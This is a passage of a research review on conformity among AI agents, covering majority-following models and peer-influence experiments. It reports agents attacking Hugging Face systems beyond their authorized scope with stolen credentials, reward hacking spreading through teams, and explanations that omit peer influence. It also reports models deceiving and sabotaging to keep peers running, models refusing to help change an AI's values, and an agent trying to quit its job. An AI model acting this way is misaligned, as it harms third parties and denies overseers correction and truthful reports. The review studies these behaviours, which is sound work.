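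Base models, which have learned only to predict text, gave in at least as often as their further-trained versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. This casts doubt on the common explanation that models give in because developers train them to please people.

In their experiment, Llama gave in on 98% of questions when the same wrong arguments appeared as its own previous turns, up from 76%. If Llama gives its own turns extra weight, seeing its own correct answer should have made it more resistant in Ni and Zou's experiment, but it gave in more often than when that answer was hidden. The two studies used different prompts and questions, and neither explains the discrepancy.

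*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines agreement with a single user and reports an internal signal more closely tied to disagreement. In twelve open-weight models, Pandey identified attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that respond differently to true and false statements. Many of the same heads were active when a user asserted something false and the model had to decide whether to agree. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore seem to help the model resist the user, and the model retains its knowledge without them. Despite the paper's title, Pandey does not claim that the model knows or intends anything, and uses "lying" only for a measurable difference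 between true and false assertions.

That signal may not carry over to the decisions that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues studied, which had no correct answer. Pandey found that when models agreed with a user's opinion, many of the same heads were involved but wrote a nearly unrelated pattern. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared factual and opinion sycophancy in two models and found that the two shared much of their representation in Gemma-3-12B but were more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B. A detector built for factual questions in one model could therefore miss an agent that goes along with an opinion, or fail in another model.

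Activations are also evidence about how far to trust the chain of thought. In *Who Convinced Whom*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) examined agents that changed their answers in a debate. They stopped each agent after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written any reasoning, and read off the answer it would give at that moment. In Qwen3.5-9B, that answer already matched the agent's new answer in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. The gap was similar in Gemma-4-E4B (49% against 13%) and smaller in Llama-3.1-8B (52% against 35%).

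Part of the gap may arise because a debating agent can copy its new answer from a peer's message, whereas an agent working alone has to come up with one. Either way, in many debates the agent had settled on its new answer before it wrote any reasons for it. The reasoning it then writes can read as if it convinced the agent, even when it played no part in the change.

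## Models of large agent populations

The live groups described so far had at most 20 agents. To study hundreds at once, researchers replace the discussion with a bare list of choices and watch whether the group agrees. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) summarizes each model's behaviour in a group of a given size with a single number, the majority force. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

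### A rule for following the majority

The program first assigns one option to half the agents and another to the rest. The options are arbitrary letters, because the models were strongly biased toward "yes" when the options were "yes" and "no". The program then picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with their current options, and asks which option it wants to support. The prompt calls the others "friends" but offers no reward and does not instruct the agent to agree. The agent has no memory of earlier rounds, and the list omits its own current option. The program records the answer and picks another agent. A round consists of as many picks as there are agents.

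The group's state is the lead *m*, the share of agents with the first option minus the share with the second. A 60–40 split gives *m* = 0.2, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. The chance *p* that an agent chooses the first option follows this rule:

*p* = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is very high, it joins even a tiny majority. The rule fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaned slightly against small majorities. Physicists use the same rule for a simple magnet in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest.

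The majority's lead grows if agents choose its option at a rate higher than its current share of the group, and shrinks if the rate is lower. On average, the lead stops changing when *m* = tanh(β*m*).

| Majority force β | Chance of choosing the larger side at 60–40 | Lasting lead *m* | Lasting split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58% | 0 | 50–50 |
| 1.2 | 62% | 0.66 | 83–17 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.96 | 98–2 |

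At β = 0.8, a side with 60% of the group receives only 58% of new choices, so its lead shrinks to zero. At β = 1.2, it receives 62%, and its lead *m*, the difference between the two sides' shares, grows until it reaches 0.66. A small lead grows only when β is above 1, because tanh(β*m*) is close to β*m* when *m* is small.

### When a group is too large to agree

A lasting majority need not be unanimous. At β = 2, an agent that sees everyone else agree picks the other option about once in 55 choices. A group of 20 will soon reach a moment when everyone agrees, but a group of 500 will have about ten dissenters at any time. In general, the chance that an agent departs from an otherwise unanimous group is close to *e*^(−2β), so a group of *N* agents has about one dissenter when β = ½ ln *N*. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations. When β is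 below this threshold, the expected wait for unanimity grows exponentially with the size of the group.

For most of the models, β also fell as the list grew longer. Llama 3 70B dropped below the threshold at about 30 agents, GPT-4o at about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo at about 1,000, although only one simulation of GPT-4 Turbo was that large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so these limits are weak evidence about current models.

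If any disagreement remains after ten rounds, the program separates the two sides and runs each as a new group. It split a population of 150 Llama 3 70B agents this way until the groups were small enough to become unanimous. The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes groups beyond the limit as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision. However, the program makes the split, and the agents, which have no memory, cannot stick to a decision. By the formula, all but about one agent in a group at its limit still agree. The majority disappears only in larger groups, once β falls below 1.

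The comparison with people is also weaker than the title suggests. No human groups took part in the experiment. The comparison relies instead on Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain roughly 150 to 300 social relationships, which is a different task from choosing a letter.

A low majority force might only mean that a model cannot tell which option is ahead. To check, the researchers asked the models to name the most frequent letter in a sequence. With 501 letters in nearly equal numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. GPT-4 Turbo still followed majorities far more strongly in the main experiment, so counting ability does not explain the difference. Prompt wording matters for some models, since two of five versions gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that the rule did not fit.

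### Groups that settle on the side they lean against

Arbitrary letters give an agent no reason to resist the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced them with 100 pairs of opinions, from "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" to "pizza" and "pasta". They tested nine newer models, including Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 mini, and added one term to the rule:

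*p* = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

The term *h* is the agent's own leaning, in the same units as the lead. An agent with *h* = 0.2 is equally likely to choose either side when its favoured side trails 40–60. If β = 2, the same agent chooses its favoured side 69% of the time when the list is evenly split.

If every agent in a group has these values, the lead stops changing when *m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)), which has three solutions. At 0.98, nearly everyone supports the favoured side. At −0.87, about 94% support the other side, and the group also stays there, because each agent reads a list one-sided enough to outweigh the leaning. The third solution, −0.43, is the boundary between these two outcomes. If more than about 72% of the agents start on the disfavoured side, the group moves further towards it. Otherwise, it returns to the favoured side.

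This trap exists only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

At β = 2 the limit is 0.27, so a group with a leaning of 0.3 would always return to its favoured side.

The simulations behaved the same way. From an even split, 50 Gemma 3 27B agents always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 45 of the 50 started on "biological sex classification", nearly every run stayed there. With renewable energy and fossil fuels, the agents settled on renewable energy from every starting point. The fitted values put more than 60% of the opinion pairs inside the trap for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers then tested 20 pairs per model, starting groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs for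 which groups stayed on that side from those for which they returned to the favoured one.

The researchers estimated *h* from agents that were reading a list of their peers' opinions. Their results show that a group can settle on the side its members would choose less often if the group were evenly divided. They don't show that agents adopt positions they would reject in isolation, as the paper describes, because an agent might answer differently without a list. "Misalignment" here also means only a departure from the group's own tendency, so a group that leans towards pizza and ends up on pasta would count.

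The models also ran with reasoning off or at its minimum wherever they had that option. Reasoning halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiments, so it might shrink the trap, but the paper does not test this.

### Tipping points and hysteresis

Outside pressure can also push a group from its favoured side into the trap. De Marzo and colleagues added "stubborn agents", list entries that always support one option, and later removed them. With 50 ordinary agents and 35 stubborn ones supporting "biological sex classification", the ordinary agents switched to that side and stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. In a similar test with renewable energy, even with 225 stubborn agents, the group returned to its original view once they were removed.

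The tipping point is the number of stubborn agents at which the group can no longer sustain its original state. Hysteresis means that the effect of a push remains after the push is removed, so two groups under identical conditions can hold opposite views because of their histories. The agents have no memory of that history. It affects them only through the list, which still shows a large majority for the new side when the next agent reads it.

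In the invented group with β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, about 20 stubborn agents would tip 50 ordinary ones to the disfavoured side, according to the paper's formula. The group would stay there even if all 20 were then removed, but adding about two stubborn agents on the favoured side would bring it back. If the ordinary agents had no leaning, it would take nine or ten stubborn agents to tip the group in either direction. These figures ignore chance fluctuations, which could tip a small group sooner.

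The paper's abstract warns that "small numbers" of adversarial agents can cause such shifts. The 35 stubborn agents in the example made up 41% of all the agents on the list. The paper reports that fewer than 10% were enough for some other opinion pairs. Tipping points also occur among people. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) found that committed minorities consistently overturned an established convention once they reached a critical size.

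An attacker may not need any extra agents, because each agent responds only to the list of peers it reads. According to the paper, a fabricated list would work as well. The scripted majority in the earlier experiments was in effect such a list.

Whether larger groups are easier to trap is unsettled. In the experiment with letters, β usually fell as groups grew. In the experiment with opinions, β stayed level or rose slightly in the three models tested with 20 to 500 agents, and the models' leanings weakened. A higher β and weaker leanings would each make a trap more likely. The two experiments used different models, prompts and options, and nobody has established which of these differences reversed the trend.

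De Marzo and colleagues also expect the problem to worsen as models improve, because the larger model in each of three families usually had the higher β. The difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5, and a higher β does not necessarily mean that better models follow wrong majorities more often. In Soffer and colleagues' study, large models rarely conformed at high rates on questions with a correct answer, whereas an agent choosing between pizza and pasta has little basis for its choice except the list.

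### How group size changes a bias

An agent in a large population may never see all the others' choices. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that meet only in pairs. At each meeting, both agents choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they differ. An agent sees the results of its last five meetings and knows nothing about the rest of the population. The model is prompted to predict the choice of a player who wants to maximize their own points.

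If agents choose between two words and remember up to five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate thousands of agents without running the model again. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words. An agent's individual bias is its preference before its first meeting, and the collective bias is how often the group settles on each word.

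The group's bias differed from the individual one in three ways:

- Interaction amplified a bias when agents that slightly favoured "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their first choices would suggest.
- It created one when GPT-4o agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African".
- It reversed one when Llama 3.1 70B agents first preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

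These outcomes became more predictable as groups grew. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the result in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so even a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

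The reversals must come from those responses to memory. In a simpler mathematical model whose agents have a fixed bias, interaction can only amplify that bias. A language model's first choice shows its preference when its memory is empty, but the model may later respond differently to a match on one word than to a match on the other. Groups of different models can therefore settle on different words even when the models' initial biases are similar. Given "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same individual bias, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". A developer who tests one agent, or a group of three, could miss a bias that appears reliably in a group of 100.

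Almost all these populations reached consensus, including very large ones. The exceptions among large groups were Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". This looks like the opposite of the result with letters, where large groups failed to agree. Flint and colleagues point to the difference in information, since their agents see only their own meetings. Their agents also have a memory and a reward for matching. The definition of consensus explains part of the contrast. Here it requires matching words in 98% of recent meetings, so a large group can reach it despite a few mismatches that would have prevented unanimity.

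### What a list of choices leaves out

The majority-force rule does not account for agents' arguments. In a group of 20, one agent that changes sides moves the lead by 0.1, whatever it says. In YS's discussions, by contrast, the effect of an open dissenter depended on what it claimed about the others. Flint and colleagues ran a version in which agents added brief reasons for their words. Bias still grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet determined whether reversals also occur in this version.

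These simulations also do not collect private answers. The agents in the experiments with lists have no memory, so an agent removed from a trapped group and asked for its opinion without the list would answer like one that had never been in the group. To ask an agent privately, an experimenter would therefore have to keep showing it the list and change only who reads the answer.

Hiding an agent's current option from it may also affect the majority force, since hiding the earlier answer changed how often Ni and Zou's agents gave in. If agents could see their own last choice, β might be quite different, which would change the tipping point.

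The choices have no consequences outside the simulation either. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo describes the letter experiment as having "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer", and expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible when agents are rewarded for matching, as in the word game, but less clear when speaking first is penalized and agreement is rewarded only if enough others follow.

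In that situation, differences between the members matter. The simulated agents are copies of one model with nearly identical prompts, so they share the same β and *h*, and which agent moves first is random. Threshold models of collective action apply more directly to joining a refusal, and they let the number of others who must act first vary from member to member.

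## Agents that break instructions because their peers do

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many wrote in their reasoning that their instructions did not allow it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning, and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

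OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of security exercises called ExploitGym. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90% quickly joined it.

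The 90% rate applies only to agents that had found the board. Most of them had exercises that were impossible to complete as instructed, and many found the board while looking for a way to cheat. They were probably more willing to break a rule than the average agent in the test, so the rate can't be used to estimate how many of the others would have joined.

### What the agents wrote about the rules

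The instructions told each agent to attack one target program through one specified weakness, and warned that any other approach would fail the exercise. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described their own or other agents' actions as unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

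Agent C in the software-update example privately disagreed with its own vote. This agent knew the rule existed, but its reasoning ends by recommending the attack.

The report describes one agent that decided to stay out entirely because it judged another agent's activity to be malicious. A second agent refrained from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. The other agents that did not join did not necessarily object to the attack, since some may have had other work or little time left.

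Peers could also hold each other back. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed the email was apparently the one that had found the way into Hugging Face.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some of them reasoned that reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it. Other agents raised their concerns on the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

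### Pressure to take risks for the group

The clearest examples of agents pressing each other involved experiments that were likely to make the agent running them fail its exercise. The agents on the board were trying to find out how OpenAI would score their work. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find volunteers for these experiments, mainly among agents that had nearly used up the budget OpenAI had given them.

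An agent called KAM1196A agreed to run one of these experiments, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise. KAM1196A had already seen an answer it was not supposed to have, which the agents believed would disqualify it, so the other agent argued that it had nothing to lose and that the results would save "hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go", and it apparently went ahead.

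In another case, an agent with a large remaining budget hesitated until others told it to sacrifice its run. It reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero. Not every agent gave in to such reasoning. The agent that had first proposed one type of experiment dropped its attempt minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its exercise too high.

These exchanges mix persuasion with peer pressure. If an agent believes it will fail anyway, "you have nothing to lose" is a good argument, whoever makes it. KAM1196A's appeal to fairness and to its earlier promise looks more like normative influence, but the agent gave both kinds of reason, and nobody ran it without the reminder.

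### Other reasons for joining

Apart from peer influence, the most obvious explanation for the cheating is that some tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be completed in the intended way. An agent with one of these tasks had a reason to cheat before it read any messages. This explains why so many agents were willing to break the rules, but not why hundreds of them turned to the same target within hours.

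A shared goal could explain that. The agents all expected the same kind of scoring, so a trick that fooled the scorer for one of them might work for all. Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these were among the main ones:

| Reason the agent gave | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
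| Solutions to its task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

The timing of the rise in participation also fits a shared goal. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and the share then rose above 90%. The confirmation made the attack more useful to every agent that wanted information about the scorer, regardless of how many others had joined. Participation would also have risen if agents were copying each other, so the timing doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

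The agents were also unusually ready to help. They shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some joined a team with little thought about whether its work would help with their own exercise. A researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain this, but the investigators did not examine that training. An agent trained to cooperate may treat a peer's request as an instruction and join a group effort because it was asked to, without inferring from the others' conduct that breaking the rule was acceptable.

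Agents also got the means to attack from the board, where they shared credentials and working methods. Most could not have joined the attack without the group, but needing the group's help is different from conforming to it. Measuring conformity would require rerunning the agents with the same discoveries on the board but no sign that others were using them. The investigators could not do this because they had no way to run the internal model.

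### How far to trust the transcripts

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and estimate that the agents in them produced well over 95% of the board's traffic. Many transcripts have small gaps. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of them, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues explain that it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published passages are paraphrases.

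A more serious limit is that AI agents did most of the transcript reading, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators checked samples of the agents' work and found errors and poor judgement. They also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

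The counts in the table come from this process, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. The counts also reflect only the reasons that agents stated. If an agent joined because others had but wrote only about the scorer, the table would list its reason as interest in the scorer.

### Urging compared with example

Experiments with scripted peers can vary the group's behaviour while keeping the task the same. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, describes one such experiment at the company. Check Point has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that controls what agents can do, and the article ends by promoting that software.

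The agent worked in a finance team and had to write a report. The file it needed was in a folder that its instructions told it not to open, so the only permitted response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read updates that the experimenters had written in the names of ten teammates. The experimenters adjusted the scenario until the agent opened the folder in roughly half of the runs, so that the teammates' updates could raise or lower that rate. The actual starting rate was 33% in one series and 44% in the other.

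| What the teammates did | Starting rate | Rate with the teammates' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the costs | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One accepted the rule, then broke it | 33% | 48% |
| Four accepted the rule, then broke it | 44% | 74% |
| Eight accepted the rule, then broke it | 44% | 98% |

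Directly urging the agent to break the rule made it more obedient. When a teammate told it that it was choosing the worse option, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical". The teammates that changed their minds neither asked the agent to follow them nor gave any reasons.

Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind signals new information, while open urging is easier to recognise as pressure. On this reading, the influence is informational, because an agent that sees eight colleagues accept a restriction and later ignore it might reasonably suspect that someone has lifted it. The experimenters could have tested this by having the teammates say, as they opened the folder, that the restriction still applied.

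The experiment also does not show that a change of mind is necessary. Runs with more reversals also had more teammates breaking the rule, and the article describes no group that quietly broke it from the start. The closest comparison is the first row of the table, where teammates claimed that several of them had already read the file. The agent broke the rule less often there, but those teammates were also urging it to break the rule.

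The article does not name the model or give confidence intervals, and it covers only one scenario. A model that was more decided at the start might have shifted much less.

### A shortcut marked as accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a preprint, reports 17 experiments, each with a design and analysis plan fixed in advance. The agents wrote code for programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The study counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code aimed at passing the faulty test.

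In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. A program marked submissions "accepted" if they passed the visible tests and "rejected" if they failed, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the correct code.

Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This contrast probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The figures appear to come from an experiment with live teams, where the experimenters did not choose which agents would see one. Some problems may make cheating easier or more tempting, and agents working on those would be more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. In a later experiment, the experimenters wrote the record that agents saw and changed only the number of accepted cheats in it. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate of the same model,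 GPT-5.6 Luna, from 44% to 96%, a smaller but still very large increase.

Vaid's other experiments changed one feature of the record or the team chat at a time. These results are also for GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Change | Cheated before the change | Cheated after it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Remove the sentence explaining how code gets accepted | 96% | 81% |
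| Add a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Have the cheater recommend the cheat in the chat | 64% | 63% |
| Have an honest teammate warn against it in the chat | 64% | 21% |

As in the Check Point experiment, recommending the violation did not make it more common. The honest warning had a large effect mainly when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted. In a direct comparison using the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% when it was marked as accepted.

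An accepted cheat shows an agent both code that works and what a teammate did, and the "accepted" label suggests that the system tolerates cheating. The label comes from an automatic check, so its influence is not strictly peer influence. When agents working alone read only the sentence explaining how code gets accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. No peer had cheated in either case.

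Working code for a cheat can also lead agents to cheat when it doesn't come from a peer. Showing lone agents a cheat with no named author raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to a teammate made no further difference. This fits Hu and Qu's results with unattributed answers. The source did matter in another comparison. All 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, compared with 72 of 84 when the same code appeared as their own earlier attempt.

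A rejected cheat could still spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet after seeing them, 59 of 172 agents also cheated. Leaving rejected work where other agents can read it may show them how to cheat.

The effect lasted into a new problem within the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The agents' weights did not change, so most of the effect seems to have depended on what remained in the conversation.

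Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when its peers did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### When a peer only talks about cheating

The average effect was much smaller when a teammate described its behaviour without showing any code. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave similar impossible programming tasks to 420 teams of three agents. Each team also had a scripted fourth member. In some teams it said that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", in others it said that it had left the test failing and reported the problem, and in the rest it said nothing.

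Across seven models, 62.9% of agents cheated when the fourth member was silent, 66.2% when it admitted cheating and 55.7% when it described an honest solution. The rates varied widely between models. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, they were 78%, 98% and 45%. Two Claude models never cheated, although over 90% of their agents read the message when there was one. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message.

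The timing of the message explains part of this. The scripted teammate spoke only after each agent had run the tests once, and by then 86% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already written code that passed the faulty test, compared with 20% of the DeepSeek agents. The message couldn't have caused those agents' decisions, so a low average may partly reflect how few agents were still undecided.

The smaller effect in this study may also come from the content of the message. Vaid's agents saw working code for their own problem, often labeled as accepted by the system. In Ozer and colleagues' teams, each agent had a different problem and read only one teammate's claim about what it had done.

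### When agents leave their peers out of the explanation

The three experiments differed in whether agents reported their peers' influence. In the Check Point experiment, the agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had changed its mind, but it never gave a teammate as the reason. It gave no explanation in about 90% of these cases, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted.

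Most of the omissions were therefore silence rather than a false explanation. The article does not mention anyone asking the agent afterwards why it had opened the folder, so it is unknown whether it would have mentioned its teammates. It is also unclear who posted the message the agent cited. If a teammate did, the agent was relying on a peer's claim, even though it did not mention any peer's example.

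Comparing the conditions still shows that the explanations were incomplete. With eight reversals, the agent opened the folder in 98 of every 100 runs, compared with 44 when nobody changed their mind. At least 54 of those violations therefore depended on the reversals. Nobody can tell which ones, because a run where the teammates made the difference can look the same as one where the agent would have opened the folder anyway.

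In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, agents often wrote that they were copying a cheat because the system had accepted it. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Because written reasoning can be incomplete, Vaid treats the experiments that changed the label as stronger evidence than these statements.

Agents may also cite their peers when those peers did not change their behavior. Ozer and colleagues found that 13.7% of cheating agents described cheating as normal in their own words after the teammate admitted cheating, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. These agents often called cheating the team's norm or established practice. Among the DeepSeek agents, 21 of the 59 that cheated after the admission made such a claim. But only 13 of 60 DeepSeek agents had followed the rule with a silent teammate, so the admission could have led only about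 that many to cheat. Several of the 21 would probably have cheated anyway, and the teammate's message gave them a justification.

The same caution applies to the agent in the Hugging Face attack that wrote "peers doing it". Laurmaa presents the sentence as a message between agents, but Wijk and colleagues quote it as one agent's reasoning, which its peers would not normally see, so the agent is less likely to have written it to please the group. The sentence still does not show that the agent would have stopped if its peers had, because the agent also gave the impossible task as a reason.

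The stated reasons can still help rule out a missing instruction as the cause, because an agent that writes that an action is out of scope has evidently represented the restriction. But they cannot establish which part of the agent's context changed its behaviour. The activation studies described earlier also suggest this limit, since debating agents had often settled on a new answer before they wrote any reasons for it.

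A company that monitors agents only through their explanations could therefore misjudge why they broke a rule. If several agents open a forbidden folder and each says its own task was urgent, the company might rewrite the tasks and leave the shared board unchanged. Laurmaa recommends keeping an ordered record of every message an agent received before it acted.

Such a record also lets developers test directly for peer influence. Suppose agent C in the software-update example installs the update against its instructions and writes that the failed test was out of date. Its developers could run C many times from the same point, with and without the messages showing that the others had installed the update. If C usually waits when those messages are missing, they influenced its decision, even though its explanation mentions only the failed test.

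## Refusal of assigned work by groups of agents

The agents in the last section broke their instructions to finish their tasks. An agent can also disobey by refusing the task, and several agents might refuse together, as workers do in a strike. No controlled study has yet shown a group of agents coordinating to refuse assigned work. The closest cases involve an agent refusing alone, agents resisting an outsider together, or rivals dropping their tasks after making a deal.

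### The nearest reported cases

Some experiments give an agent work that would lead to another agent's shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers research from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which leading models used deception and sabotage to keep other models running, which the researchers call "peer preservation". Some models refused openly instead. According to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 called the shutdown "unethical" and argued that its peer deserved an appeals process. A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, also recorded open refusals and found that models protected human colleagues about as much as AI ones. In these tests, one agent makes the decision and its peer has no part in it, so they cannot refuse jointly.

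Separate models can also refuse the same kind of work without any contact. *Refusals that could become catastrophic* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all refused to help make significant changes to an AI's values. The post warns that if AI systems come to do most AI research, such refusals could prevent people from repairing a badly trained model. If every available copy refused for its own reasons, the repair would stop just as it would if the copies had coordinated.

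*What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, describes the AI Village, a long-running public experiment whose agents share a goal and a group chat and have their own computers, memory files and email. AI Digest, which runs the Village, reports that an outsider once emailed the agents in Russian and told them to start debating. The agents checked with the operator and refused. They refused as a group, but the email was not assigned work, and their refusal upheld the operator's authority.

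In the same period, the Village's agents ignored repeated instructions to focus on their goal because they were investigating supposed faults in the platform. Missing work is poor evidence of refusal, since agents also leave work undone when they are distracted.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira describes a two-week exploratory study in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email, chat and persistent memory. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner. They coordinated to resist a recurring manipulation attempt without being told to. This is the closest case in form to a coordinated refusal, because the agents negotiated their response. But it is a single episode without a control, and the agents were resisting manipulation rather than refusing a task from their owner.

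The behaviour most like a strike came from an agent acting alone. Android Authority describes an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which different models each ran a radio station. Claude's broadcasts increasingly focused on unions, burnout and workers' rights. Eventually Claude questioned whether making it broadcast nonstop was ethical, and it tried to quit. Andon Labs responded with automatic messages of encouragement.

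### The overwork experiment

Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, tried to find out whether bad working conditions produce such complaints. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarize a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions:

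| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of revision with no explanation of what was wrong |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a skew towards a human-operated system |
| Manager | Respectful or curt |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

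Agents that repeatedly had to revise adequate work became more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in and to write in support of collective organization. Models differed in the views they expressed and in how they responded to the conditions. Some of their output showed that they recognized they were in a study.

In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. New agents read these notes and then did the light version of the work. On average, those with notes from overworked agents expressed more radical attitudes. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro warned the next worker about systems that enforce rules arbitrarily and advised it to look for recourse and, if it found none, to "simply execute the task as given".

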